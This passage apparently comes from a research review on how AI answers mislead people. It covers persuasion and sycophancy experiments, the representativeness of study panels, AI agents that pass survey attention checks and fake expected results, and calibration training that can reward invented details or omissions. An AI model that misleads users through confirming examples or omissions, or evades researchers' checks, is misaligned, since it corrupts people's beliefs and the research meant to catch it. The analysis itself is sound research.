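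In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online and had some of them play the adviser, while others talked to GPT-5. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. Nobody earned anything for a right answer, so all these rates are probably higher than they would be when people have more to lose. The setting was also unusual because the adviser argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. An ordinary assistant's mistakes might be less persuasive, or they might be more persuasive if it doesn't have to invent a case for them.

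### Labelling statements as misleading

Jones and colleagues also looked for paltering in the text. They had a language model label all 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, false statements and misleading statements. Misleading statements appeared without false ones in only 51 conversations (1.4%).

This is weak evidence that models rarely palter. The advisers were allowed to lie, so they had no reason to avoid it. The label for false statements also appears to cover repeating the assigned answer when it is wrong, which an adviser can hardly avoid when arguing for it. The third experiment by Costello and colleagues is better evidence of what a model does when its instructions rule out lying.

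The labels are also unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 140 conversations by hand, and they agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.36 for misleading statements and 0.76 for false ones. If two raters each call 37% of conversations misleading, they will agree on 53% of conversations by chance, and a kappa of 0.36 means that they agree on about 70%.

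Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. Under the labelling model's instructions, a misapplied scientific principle is misleading but faulty reasoning from true premises is false, and many bad arguments fit both descriptions. The instructions also give "A is the correct answer" as an example of a misleading statement, although it is false if A is wrong.

Even with better definitions, raters would find misleading omissions hard to label, mainly because they have to know the missing fact and guess what the student will conclude without it. For example, one of the study's questions is whether sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. An adviser might mention the Coriolis effect, the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, without adding that it is far too weak to matter in a sink. Two careful raters can make different guesses about what the student will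 conclude, and both can be right about different students.

Researchers can avoid this guess by asking the student, before and after the conversation, which way sinks drain. They also don't have to agree on which sentence was misleading. This is a strong reason to score beliefs rather than label text, especially when an answer contains no false statements.

Labels are still useful for finding out how a conversation misled someone. Jones and colleagues found that the odds of success were about 1.5 times as high when a model made misleading statements, though this is a correlation. A researcher could test whether such a statement had an effect by removing it for half the participants.

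Text labels can also catch errors that a narrow belief question misses. When human advisers argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations still contained false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A student persuaded by that claim would score better on the question but leave with a new false belief about Everest.

### Assistants that nobody told to mislead

The evidence on ordinary assistants is more reassuring. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about four political topics, including immigration and climate change. They researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated all the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and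 a Mistral model.

People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, especially on the topics they had researched. In the researchers' statistical model, research improved this discrimination between true and false statements by 0.26, and the improvement was only 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the benefit of chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third smaller than that of search to 50% larger. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search users.

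Luettgau and colleagues then told GPT-4o either to persuade people or to agree with them, and found no difference from the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the findings on conspiracy theories, but some people could have been misled even if the average didn't change. The persuasive model argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have made some people more accurate and others less, with little net effect. A model that agrees with everyone could likewise strengthen both true and false beliefs. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report separate results for people whom the model pushed away from the truth.

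Two other studies had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence, even though the comparison group also had a good source.

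These studies show that chatbots usually leave people better informed about the facts the researchers ask about. The studies provide less evidence about answers that are true but one-sided, and averaging over many facts can hide the harm those answers do.

An ordinary model can also mislead people through its choice of examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave another sequence.

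When people saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When the researchers told the model to choose sequences that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, 8.4% found it. When the model had no instructions about how to choose sequences, 5.9% found it, and people's confidence in their guesses rose about as much as when the model was told to confirm them.

This happens because people treat chosen examples as if they were random. Suppose the numbers go up to 20, and someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". Eight sequences fit this guess, while 1,000 fit the real rule. If the model picked sequences at random, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the guess as under the real rule, so seeing it should make her far more confident in her guess. But if the model chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, she learns nothing from it about which rule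 is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that even a perfectly rational person who doesn't realize the examples were chosen this way will grow surer of a guess without getting any closer to the truth.

Every sequence in the confirming condition was a true example of the rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors. The game exaggerates the danger, because its first sequence encourages a guess that is too narrow, and confirming examples can't reveal that mistake. But the same thing could happen when someone asks an assistant for evidence that a diet works and gets only success stories.

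### After the AI has gone

A conversation that improves someone's beliefs about one question can also affect how well she judges the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct verdict, and judged them again. Then they judged new items alone.

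Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this drop was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people had not become more suspicious of everything.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to rely on the AI and stopped looking closely for themselves. If so, measuring people's beliefs about the items discussed would not detect the harm, because those beliefs became more accurate.

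However, the evidence for a loss of skill is weak. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy after AI help fell by 8.5 points more, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 6 points for that difference, so chance could explain it. People may also have been tired by the end of each session, or the later fakes may have been harder, since the researchers spread only 49 items across the three sessions. The study had no group that judged the same items for a month without AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

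## Who takes part in the studies and who uses the systems

Most of the receivers in these experiments were students or people paid to take part in online studies. If they read answers differently from the people who use AI systems, they represent those users less well.

### Five panels

| Study | Receivers | Whom the researchers selected |
|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | 5 Mechanical Turk workers | US workers with "Master" status, an approval rate above 98% and a perfect score on a trial task |
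| Soós and colleagues, first study | 30 undergraduates | Students of science, technology, engineering or mathematics |
| Jones and colleagues, first two experiments | 123 and 128 psychology students, aged about 21 on average | Students who passed attention checks and said they had not looked anything up |
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 Prolific participants per experiment | People in the United States |
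| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 US adults over four experiments | Computer users who passed attention and bot checks and were unsure about a conspiracy theory |

The study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the smallest panel and the strictest screening. To qualify, workers had to judge four sample answers, two confident and two clearly unsure, the way the researchers expected. About one item in ten in the main task was a similar check, and the researchers removed anyone who failed one. This kept out people who click at random, but it probably also kept out people who distrust a confident tone, so the panel consisted of workers who already responded to tone as expected. Users who pay less attention to tone would benefit less from a model trained to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

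With five workers, one person's habits can also affect a large share of the judgements. Different workers judged the two models' answers, so some of the measured difference between the models could come from differences between the workers.

Costello and colleagues had nearly 4,000 participants, which makes their averages much more precise, but the participants weren't necessarily typical. The researchers recruited them through Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents, and the average age was 59 in the first two experiments and between 46 and 48 in the others.

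### The people who use AI systems

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of American adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Use falls steeply with age. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of people aged 18 to 29 use ChatGPT, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 19% of those 65 or older. The psychology students are therefore close in age to the group most likely to use ChatGPT, while the first two conspiracy panels are much older than typical users.

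These surveys count anyone who ever uses a chatbot, so a person who tried one twice counts as much as someone who uses one every hour. They also leave out people who never open a chatbot but read AI summaries in search results.

The tasks in the studies also differ from what people use these systems for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking the system to produce something, and 11% as expressing feelings or views. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the same research, breaks use down by topic, with 28.3% for practical guidance, 28.1% for writing, and 21.3% for finding information. Trivia questions resemble finding information, but they don't resemble requests for advice about how to treat a sore knee or talk to a landlord. When someone has ChatGPT draft a letter, the person most at risk of being misled may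 be the recipient, and none of the five panels includes such a person.

Most of this use is personal. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that the share of conversations unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. But OpenAI's figures understate use at work. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans and leaves out the company's coding tool and its business and education products. It also reports that growth had spread across age groups and countries, so a panel that resembled ChatGPT's users in 2024 may not resemble them now.

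### Differences that change how people read an answer

A mismatch between the panel and the users matters only if they differ in a trait that affects how much an answer changes people's beliefs. If 60-year-olds and 25-year-olds respond alike, a panel with the wrong mix of ages still gives the right average.

Costello and colleagues looked for traits of this kind with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict larger or smaller effects. They pooled conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those in which the model followed its instructions. For each person, they estimated a "swing", the difference between how belief would change if the model argued for the theory and if it argued against it. Someone whose belief would rise by 12 points in one case and fall by 14 in the other has a swing of 26. The average swing was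 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

Among people's characteristics, attitudes to AI were the strongest predictors of the swing. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had swings 5.4 points larger. Swings were 4.2 points smaller with frequent AI use and 1.6 points smaller with more education. Politics, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with the swing, so the high average age of the first two panels is less of a problem than it looks, at least for this task.

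People tend to use tools they trust, so trust and frequent use probably go together. If the two estimates are on the same scale and can be added, someone one standard deviation above average on both would have a swing only 1.2 points larger than average. A study that recorded only one of these traits could easily misjudge how heavy users respond.

Nearly all the theories were false, so the swing combines the harm from a misleading model with the benefit from a corrective one and does not measure how easily someone is misled. A person whose belief would rise 20 points or fall 6 has the same swing as a person whose belief would rise 6 or fall 20, though the first is much easier to mislead. Women had somewhat larger swings than men, mainly because the debunking conversations moved them more. When the model promoted a theory, there was no reliable difference between women and men.

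The result doesn't show that practice makes people harder to mislead, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI frequently. Sceptical people may get more out of AI and use it more. Jones and colleagues found that students learned to discount a bad adviser only when they got feedback, which ordinary users often don't get.

The topic of a conversation predicted the swing about as well as who the participant was. The estimated swing was 38.7 points for the theory that the 11 September attacks were an "inside job" and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, an American military base. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the most and least movable quarters of participants. Researchers who recruit a representative panel may still get the wrong answer if their questions are unrepresentative.

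Knowledge of a subject also changes how people read an answer. Laypeople followed wrong advice about skin disease when physicians did not, and a science student is more likely than most people to ask what happened in the placebo group. Soós and colleagues recommend testing readers from outside the sciences. Habits of thought may matter too. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire about enjoyment of effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best. But Danry and colleagues found no significant protection among people who did well on a test of reflective thinking, so thinking style is a weak basis for adjusting a panel.

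The bilingual players in the study by Rathi and colleagues relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a study of confident wording that tests only Americans reading English can't show how users elsewhere respond to cautious phrases.

Having more at stake could make people either harder or easier to mislead. Participants in the Mechanical Turk study knew that their final pay didn't depend on how many answers they judged correctly. Someone with a frightening diagnosis has far more reason to read carefully, but also more reason to hope that a treatment works. Little evidence shows which effect is stronger. The poll coverage by Guskin and Schreier suggests that Americans are increasingly asking chatbots about their own health.

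Users can also look things up, which most of these panels could not do. However, many people in the study by Yazan and colleagues never visited an ordinary website to check an answer.

### Reweighting a panel

If researchers know which traits affect how much an answer misleads people, they can correct for a panel that doesn't match the population. Suppose an answer misleads frequent AI users by an average of 4 points and everyone else by 12. In a panel with 80% frequent users, the average effect is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 points. If only 40% of the population are frequent users, the average effect in the population would be 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 points. Researchers who recorded how often each participant uses AI can calculate the second figure without running the study again.

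The corrected figure of 8.8 is less precise than the original 5.6 because it relies heavily on a few people. If the panel has 100 members, and changes in belief have a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, the standard error is 2.5 points for the 5.6 and about 3.5 points for the 8.8. A representative panel of 50 people would give an estimate about as precise as the corrected one.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average over people or over answers read. Frequent users might be 40% of people but read 90% of the answers. The average effect per answer read would then be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 points, lower than the panel's 8.8. The panel's figure is the right one for the average harm if everyone read the answer once, while 4.8 is closer to the average effect across all the answers a system gives.

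Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel. If every member is a frequent user, the data don't show how infrequent users respond, whatever weights are applied. Some researchers use language models to simulate the missing people, but this only helps if the models respond as those people would.

It also fails when panel members differ from other people in ways nobody recorded. Infrequent AI users who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with computers than those who don't. If the answer misleads those who sign up by 12 points and those who don't by 20, and nearly all infrequent users don't sign up, the true population effect is about 13.6 points. The researchers would still report 8.8, and they couldn't detect the error from their data.

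Weighting also cannot correct for a condition that every participant shared. If the researchers told everyone not to look anything up, the sample includes no one who was free to search and whose answers could be given more weight.

### Inattentive people, impostors and AI respondents

All of this assumes that each response comes from a person who read the answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that this assumption is no longer safe. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an AI agent that completes online surveys on its own. It keeps to an assigned age, income and level of education, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five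 digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

The agent could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and supply answers that confirmed it. For a study of misleading answers, this is worse than random noise. Suppose an answer moves people's beliefs by 10 points, and a tenth of the responses come from agents. If the agents' ratings never change, the study finds an effect of 9 points. If the agents guess the hypothesis and move their ratings by 40 points, the study finds an effect of 13. Careless people do milder damage, because they only shrink the measured effect. If a tenth of the panel clicks at random, the measured harm of the partial answer about the drug falls from 0.48 to about 0.43.

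Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but did not show that many agents do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish agents that finish a survey when given the link from agents that maintain an undetected account on a recruitment platform. Only the second kind could contaminate a managed panel on a large scale, and Westwood did not test whether an agent can maintain such an account. The objection is fair, although one member of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

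Better evidence on how common the problem is came in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. They kept the five tests that best separated people from agents. One looked for unnatural typing, another asked questions that AI answers too well, and two used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. These are the shares that failed at least one of the five, for the in-person group and the three marketplaces in the table of panels:

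| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

If people online failed as rarely as people in person, and every agent failed, agents would account for about 4% of responses on Prolific, 10% on Cint and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are probably too high, because a person who pastes in text can also fail. The Cint figure is based on nine failures, so it is very rough.

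A study that Prolific funded found much lower rates. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool. The rates differ between the two studies, but Mechanical Turk did by far the worst in both. This is less of a problem for the 2024 study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who recruited on Mechanical Turk before such agents were widely available and screened their workers closely. A new study that recruited there without that screening would be hard to trust.

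People who use AI to help them answer are probably more common than agents, and the tests used by Zhang and colleagues may miss them. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though they may not all have used AI. Such help is most harmful when a study asks readers to restate an answer in their own words. It also affects studies that forbid checking, since a participant who consults another chatbot may reject a wrong answer that would otherwise have misled her.

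Some survey respondents suspected of being bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, in which people abroad with little English pose as eligible respondents. These people may see no difference between "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm certain", which would undermine a study of how wording affects reliance.

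No single defence is enough. The literature review *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research* concludes that attention checks catch careless people and some bots but not deliberate fraud. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* suggests blocking pasted text, collecting spoken answers or supervising sessions by video call. Costello and colleagues blocked pasting during the conversations, and their main estimates barely changed under different screening thresholds.

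Researchers should also vary their tests and keep them secret. The tests used by Zhang and colleagues caught agents every time when the designers had not seen the tests, but never caught an agent whose designer knew them. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cheaper models will weaken this financial protection, so the best long-term check may be to run part of each study in person and compare the results.

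Strict screening leaves a panel of unusually careful readers, but many real users skim. They might miss a caveat in the fourth paragraph that everyone on the panel noticed, so a study that screens out skimmers would rate the answer as less misleading than it is in practice.

### From panels to deployed systems

Developers can study real users through chat logs instead of recruiting people to stand in for them. But the logs seldom show what users came to believe. A user who reads that 8 of 10 patients recovered after taking a drug may close the window without replying. If she asks where to buy the drug, her question gives some evidence of what she believes, but users who reply may differ from those who don't. OpenAI's categories describe the user's request, so a message counts as "asking" whether the answer informed or misled her.

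A developer could fill this gap by asking a random sample of users what they believe after getting an answer, and showing some of them a fuller version of it. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how people rely on each new version of a system before releasing it. Neither method would cover every answer, so researchers also need a way to combine effects measured in a panel with the number of people a message reaches.

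Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how posts about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They first measured this effect in experiments with 18,725 people. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to extend the estimates to 13,206 links, far more than they could test directly, and combined each link's estimated effect with the number of people who had seen it on Facebook.

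Multiplying each post's effect per viewer by its number of viewers can reverse the ranking of which posts do the most harm. Suppose a false post lowers the intention to get vaccinated by 2 points per viewer and reaches a million people, while an accurate but misleading post lowers it by 0.5 points and reaches 50 million. The totals are 2 million and 25 million points, so the second post does more than twelve times as much harm.

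MIT Sloan (2024) reports that misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged misinformation, but far more people saw them. The unflagged posts had 46 times as much impact overall, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. The health news service CIDRAP gives the example of a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The story contained no false statements, and more than 50 million people on Facebook viewed it, over six times the views of all the flagged content combined.

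The method is limited as a measure of misleadingness because it assumes that a post has the same effect in a Facebook feed as in an experiment. It also measures whether people became less willing to be vaccinated, not whether their beliefs became less accurate. To show that the *Tribune* story misled people, researchers would have to ask readers how likely a healthy person is to die from the vaccine and compare their answers with the actual risk.

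The method would be harder to apply to AI answers, because millions of people can see the same Facebook post, while an AI system may write a new answer for each user. Researchers would first have to sort answers into groups, such as those that say a drug works and leave out the placebo figure. They would need logs, which usually only the developer has, to count how many people received each kind. They would then test a sample from each group on a panel, reweighted to match the people who ask that question.

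Suppose a million people ask about the drug and 30% get the partial answer. If half of those 300,000 are trusting and half are suspicious, their squared error rises by an average of 0.24 compared with no answer, for a total of 72,000. Suppose another 5,000 people get a false answer that leaves them certain the drug works. Their squared error rises by 0.84 each, for a total of 4,200, so the partial answer does about 17 times as much harm overall.

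The total also depends on what people would have read otherwise. If they would have found a web page with both recovery figures, the average harm of the partial answer is 0.39 and the total is 117,000. Logs would give the numbers of users, but what those users would have read instead would have to be estimated by experiment or guessed. Multiplying by the number of users also magnifies small errors in the measured effect. If a panel overestimates the harm of the partial answer by 0.05, the total is 15,000 too high, which is more than three times the total harm from the false answer. The answers seen by the most people therefore need the largest and most representative panels.

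## Training a model against a simulated listener that accepts or rejects answers

Training a model on how receivers react to its answers takes tens of thousands of reactions. Collecting that many from a human panel would be expensive, so researchers have used a second language model as the receiver. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did this in 2024 with LACIE, which trains a model to sound confident only when it is likely to be right. They wanted to correct both explicit signs of confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", and implicit ones, such as an authoritative tone or added detail.

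### Making the training data

The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with known answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each one ten times and was told to convey in a sentence or two how confident it was and why. A follow-up prompt extracted the short answer from each response, and a program marked it right if it matched the answer key.

Mistral-7B also played the listener. The researchers prompted it to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept answers that sounded confident. They then recorded the probability it assigned to accepting each answer.

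A listener that recognises an answer may judge its content instead of its tone. When the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most of what the speaker wrote. The researchers therefore replaced each mention of the short answer with a placeholder. The listener could still see the phrase "100% sure" in a response about who wrote *Paradise Lost*, but not which author the response named.

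Independent evidence suggests that masking was necessary. For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked people and ten language models how likely a speaker thought a claim was when the speaker used a phrase such as "probable". Seven of the models interpreted the phrases much as people did. But the models' estimates depended far more than people's on whether the claim was true, although the question was only about the speaker's belief. When asked for headlines about two findings that scientists called "probable", ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are driving climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

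Finally, the researchers converted the listener's probabilities into accept-or-reject decisions using the median, 0.66, as the threshold, so the listener accepted about half the training responses. That suited a speaker that was right a little over half the time. If a speaker were right 90% of the time, a listener with a median threshold would still reject half its responses, and at least 40% of all its responses would be right but rejected.

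### Ranking four answers to one question

The researchers ranked responses by whether the answer was correct and whether the listener accepted it. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first. Right answers that it rejected ranked next, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked last.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the speaker gives these four responses:

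| Response | Answer | Listener's probability of accepting | Decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra. I'm completely sure." | Right | 0.92 | Accept | Joint first |
| "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure." | Wrong | 0.30 | Reject | Joint first |
| "Maybe Canberra. I'm guessing." | Right | 0.25 | Reject | Third |
| "It's Sydney. I lived there for years." | Wrong | 0.88 | Accept | Last |

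Four responses make six pairs, and one pair is a tie, so five pairs have a better and a worse response. The researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each of these five types, or 13,785 in all.

They then trained the speaker with direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses to the same question and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. An older approach first trains a separate model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation doesn't need that separate model.

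If that ratio has grown by a factor of r, the penalty for the pair is the natural logarithm of 1 + 1/r^β, where β is a setting the researcher chooses. At the start of training, r is 1, so the penalty is 0.69. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write the confident "Canberra" and the confident "Sydney", and the trained model is three times as likely to write "Canberra" as "Sydney". Then r is 3, and with β set to 1, the penalty falls to 0.29. Further increases in r reduce the penalty by less and less, so training concentrates on the pairs where the model has improved least.

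One type of pair looks perverse because it ranks the hesitant "Sydney" above the hesitant "Canberra", so a fifth of the pairs favour a wrong answer over a right one. Another two-fifths favour the right answer, which probably explains why the training did little damage to accuracy. On the questions the models still answered, accuracy did not fall by more than about a percentage point in any of the six models tested.

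### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared LACIE with a version of the training that preferred right answers to wrong ones and ignored the listener. Without this comparison, any improvement might have come from learning which answers were right. These are the results for 1,000 new trivia questions, with Mistral-7B again as the listener:

| Speaker model | Training | Discrimination | Calibration error | Accepted answers that were right | Questions not answered |
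|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Correctness only | 58% | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | LACIE | 74% | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness only | 63% | 0.24 | 63% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | LACIE | 72% | 0.12 | 70% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correctness only | 65% | 0.21 | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | LACIE | 80% | 0.14 | 84% | 33% |

Discrimination, the listener's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was between 53% and 57% before training. Guessing would score 50%, so the models' tone gave almost no indication of whether they were right.

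The advantage over correctness-only training was less consistent for models already tuned for conversation. It was 22 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for Llama 3 70B, but only 1 for Llama 3 8B, whose calibration was about the same under both methods.

The listener in this test had also labelled the training data, so some of the gain could come from the model learning that listener's quirks. Only a test with people could rule this out.

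### The test with people

The researchers chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and showed workers the answers from the original and trained models. After they excluded answers that workers already knew, 79 and 78 remained. The published counts imply these acceptance rates:

| | Original model | Trained with LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
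| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

Workers wrongly accepted or rejected 48% of the original model's answers. They would have done just as well by rejecting every answer. With the trained model, they were wrong 31% of the time.

If all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the fall in false acceptances would run from about 15 to 55 percentage points. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for the change in acceptance of correct answers runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of 15, so we can't conclude that people remained just as willing to accept correct answers after the training. The real intervals are wider, because only five people made all the judgements and each person's decisions are likely to be related.

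The workers' instructions were also slightly inconsistent. Under the stated scoring rule, workers gained one point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost one point for accepting a wrong answer, and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it earns 2p − 1 points on average and rejecting it earns 1 − 1.5p, so accepting is better only when p is above about 57%. But workers were told to reject answers that were less than 50% likely to be right. The same instructions applied to both models, so the inconsistency probably had little effect on the comparison.

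These results come from small models from 2024, and half the questions were ones the original model got wrong, so the 76% and 41% figures are not estimates of how often people accept wrong answers from current systems.

### Selective hedging, abstention and tone

LACIE improved discrimination, so the model's hedging was selective. Hedging every answer would have made people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. The training did not add knowledge, since Mistral-7B was right on 60% of the questions it answered, compared with 59% before. Apparently the original model already had some information about which answers were doubtful, and the training taught it to express that doubt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a later method. Most of the errors that remained after it came with low confidence.

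On trivia questions, selective hedging reduces misleadingness. The main false belief a listener might form is that a wrong answer is right, and a well-placed "I'm not sure" weakens that belief.

The trained models also began to say "I don't know", although none of the training responses did. Mistral-7B left 25% of questions unanswered after training, up from 1%. The original model was right on a third of the questions the trained one declined, so for every 100 questions, the user lost about 8 right answers and avoided about 17 wrong ones. The tradeoff was worse for Llama 3 70B, which was originally right on 47% of the questions it later declined. The conversational Llama models declined far less often after training (8% and 5% of questions), so better calibration doesn't require so much abstention.

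Abstention can explain only part of the gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. A judge model rated 27% of the original Mistral-7B's answers truthful, 39% after correctness-only training and 55% after LACIE. The share of answers that gave any information fell from 99% for the original model to 90% after LACIE. Even if every uninformative answer was rated truthful, at least 45% of the LACIE model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% of the original's.

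The trained model could be rude when it was confident. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting.

A bigger problem is that the trained model also added more details to its answers. The researchers had noticed that models often invent details, such as a memory of seeing a film in the cinema. LACIE's answer key covers only the short answer, so a correct answer with a made-up memory gets the top rank if the listener accepts it. The training can therefore reward false statements that make true answers more convincing.

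### What a listener that sees only tone cannot detect

A masked listener can't detect a misleading omission, and the training may encourage one. In the drug example, suppose the user asks only how patients on the drug did, and the answer key says that 8 of 10 recovered. A confident response with only that figure is right and the listener accepts it, so it ranks first. A fuller response that adds the placebo figure is also right but sounds less certain. If the listener rejects it for that reason, LACIE will train the model to leave out the placebo figure.

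Even if the mask were removed and the listener could read everything, it would still be correct to accept that 8 of 10 patients recovered. The researcher would have to ask it whether the drug works and score its belief about that. The listener would also have to not know the real answer, which is easiest to arrange with an invented drug. Band and colleagues use a design closer to this one, in which readers give probability forecasts on a question after reading a text.

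### Replacing the listener with a scoring rule

Most of the later methods covered here drop the listener and train the model to state its own confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfTuner* that LACIE relies on a model's inaccurate judgement of which responses sound confident.

ConfTuner instead has the model state a percentage after its answer. The training penalty is the average squared error across the possible percentages, weighted by the probability that the model would state each one. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of stating 0%, a 30% chance of stating 50% and a 50% chance of stating 100%. If its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.575. If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.275. The model minimises the expected penalty by always stating the percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

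Li and colleagues retrained LACIE on the same models and data to compare it with ConfTuner. Across five sets of questions, the average calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.28 without training, 0.24 with LACIE and 0.11 with ConfTuner. ConfTuner needed 2,000 sampled responses, while LACIE used 100,000. However, the test mostly scored stated percentages, which ConfTuner trains directly, whereas LACIE trains the impression a whole response makes on a listener.

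LACIE uses the answer key to label answers right or wrong, so the simulated listener doesn't have to identify correct answers. It only judges how confident a response sounds. The objection to listener-made labels therefore applies only to these judgments, which need to match the ones people would make.

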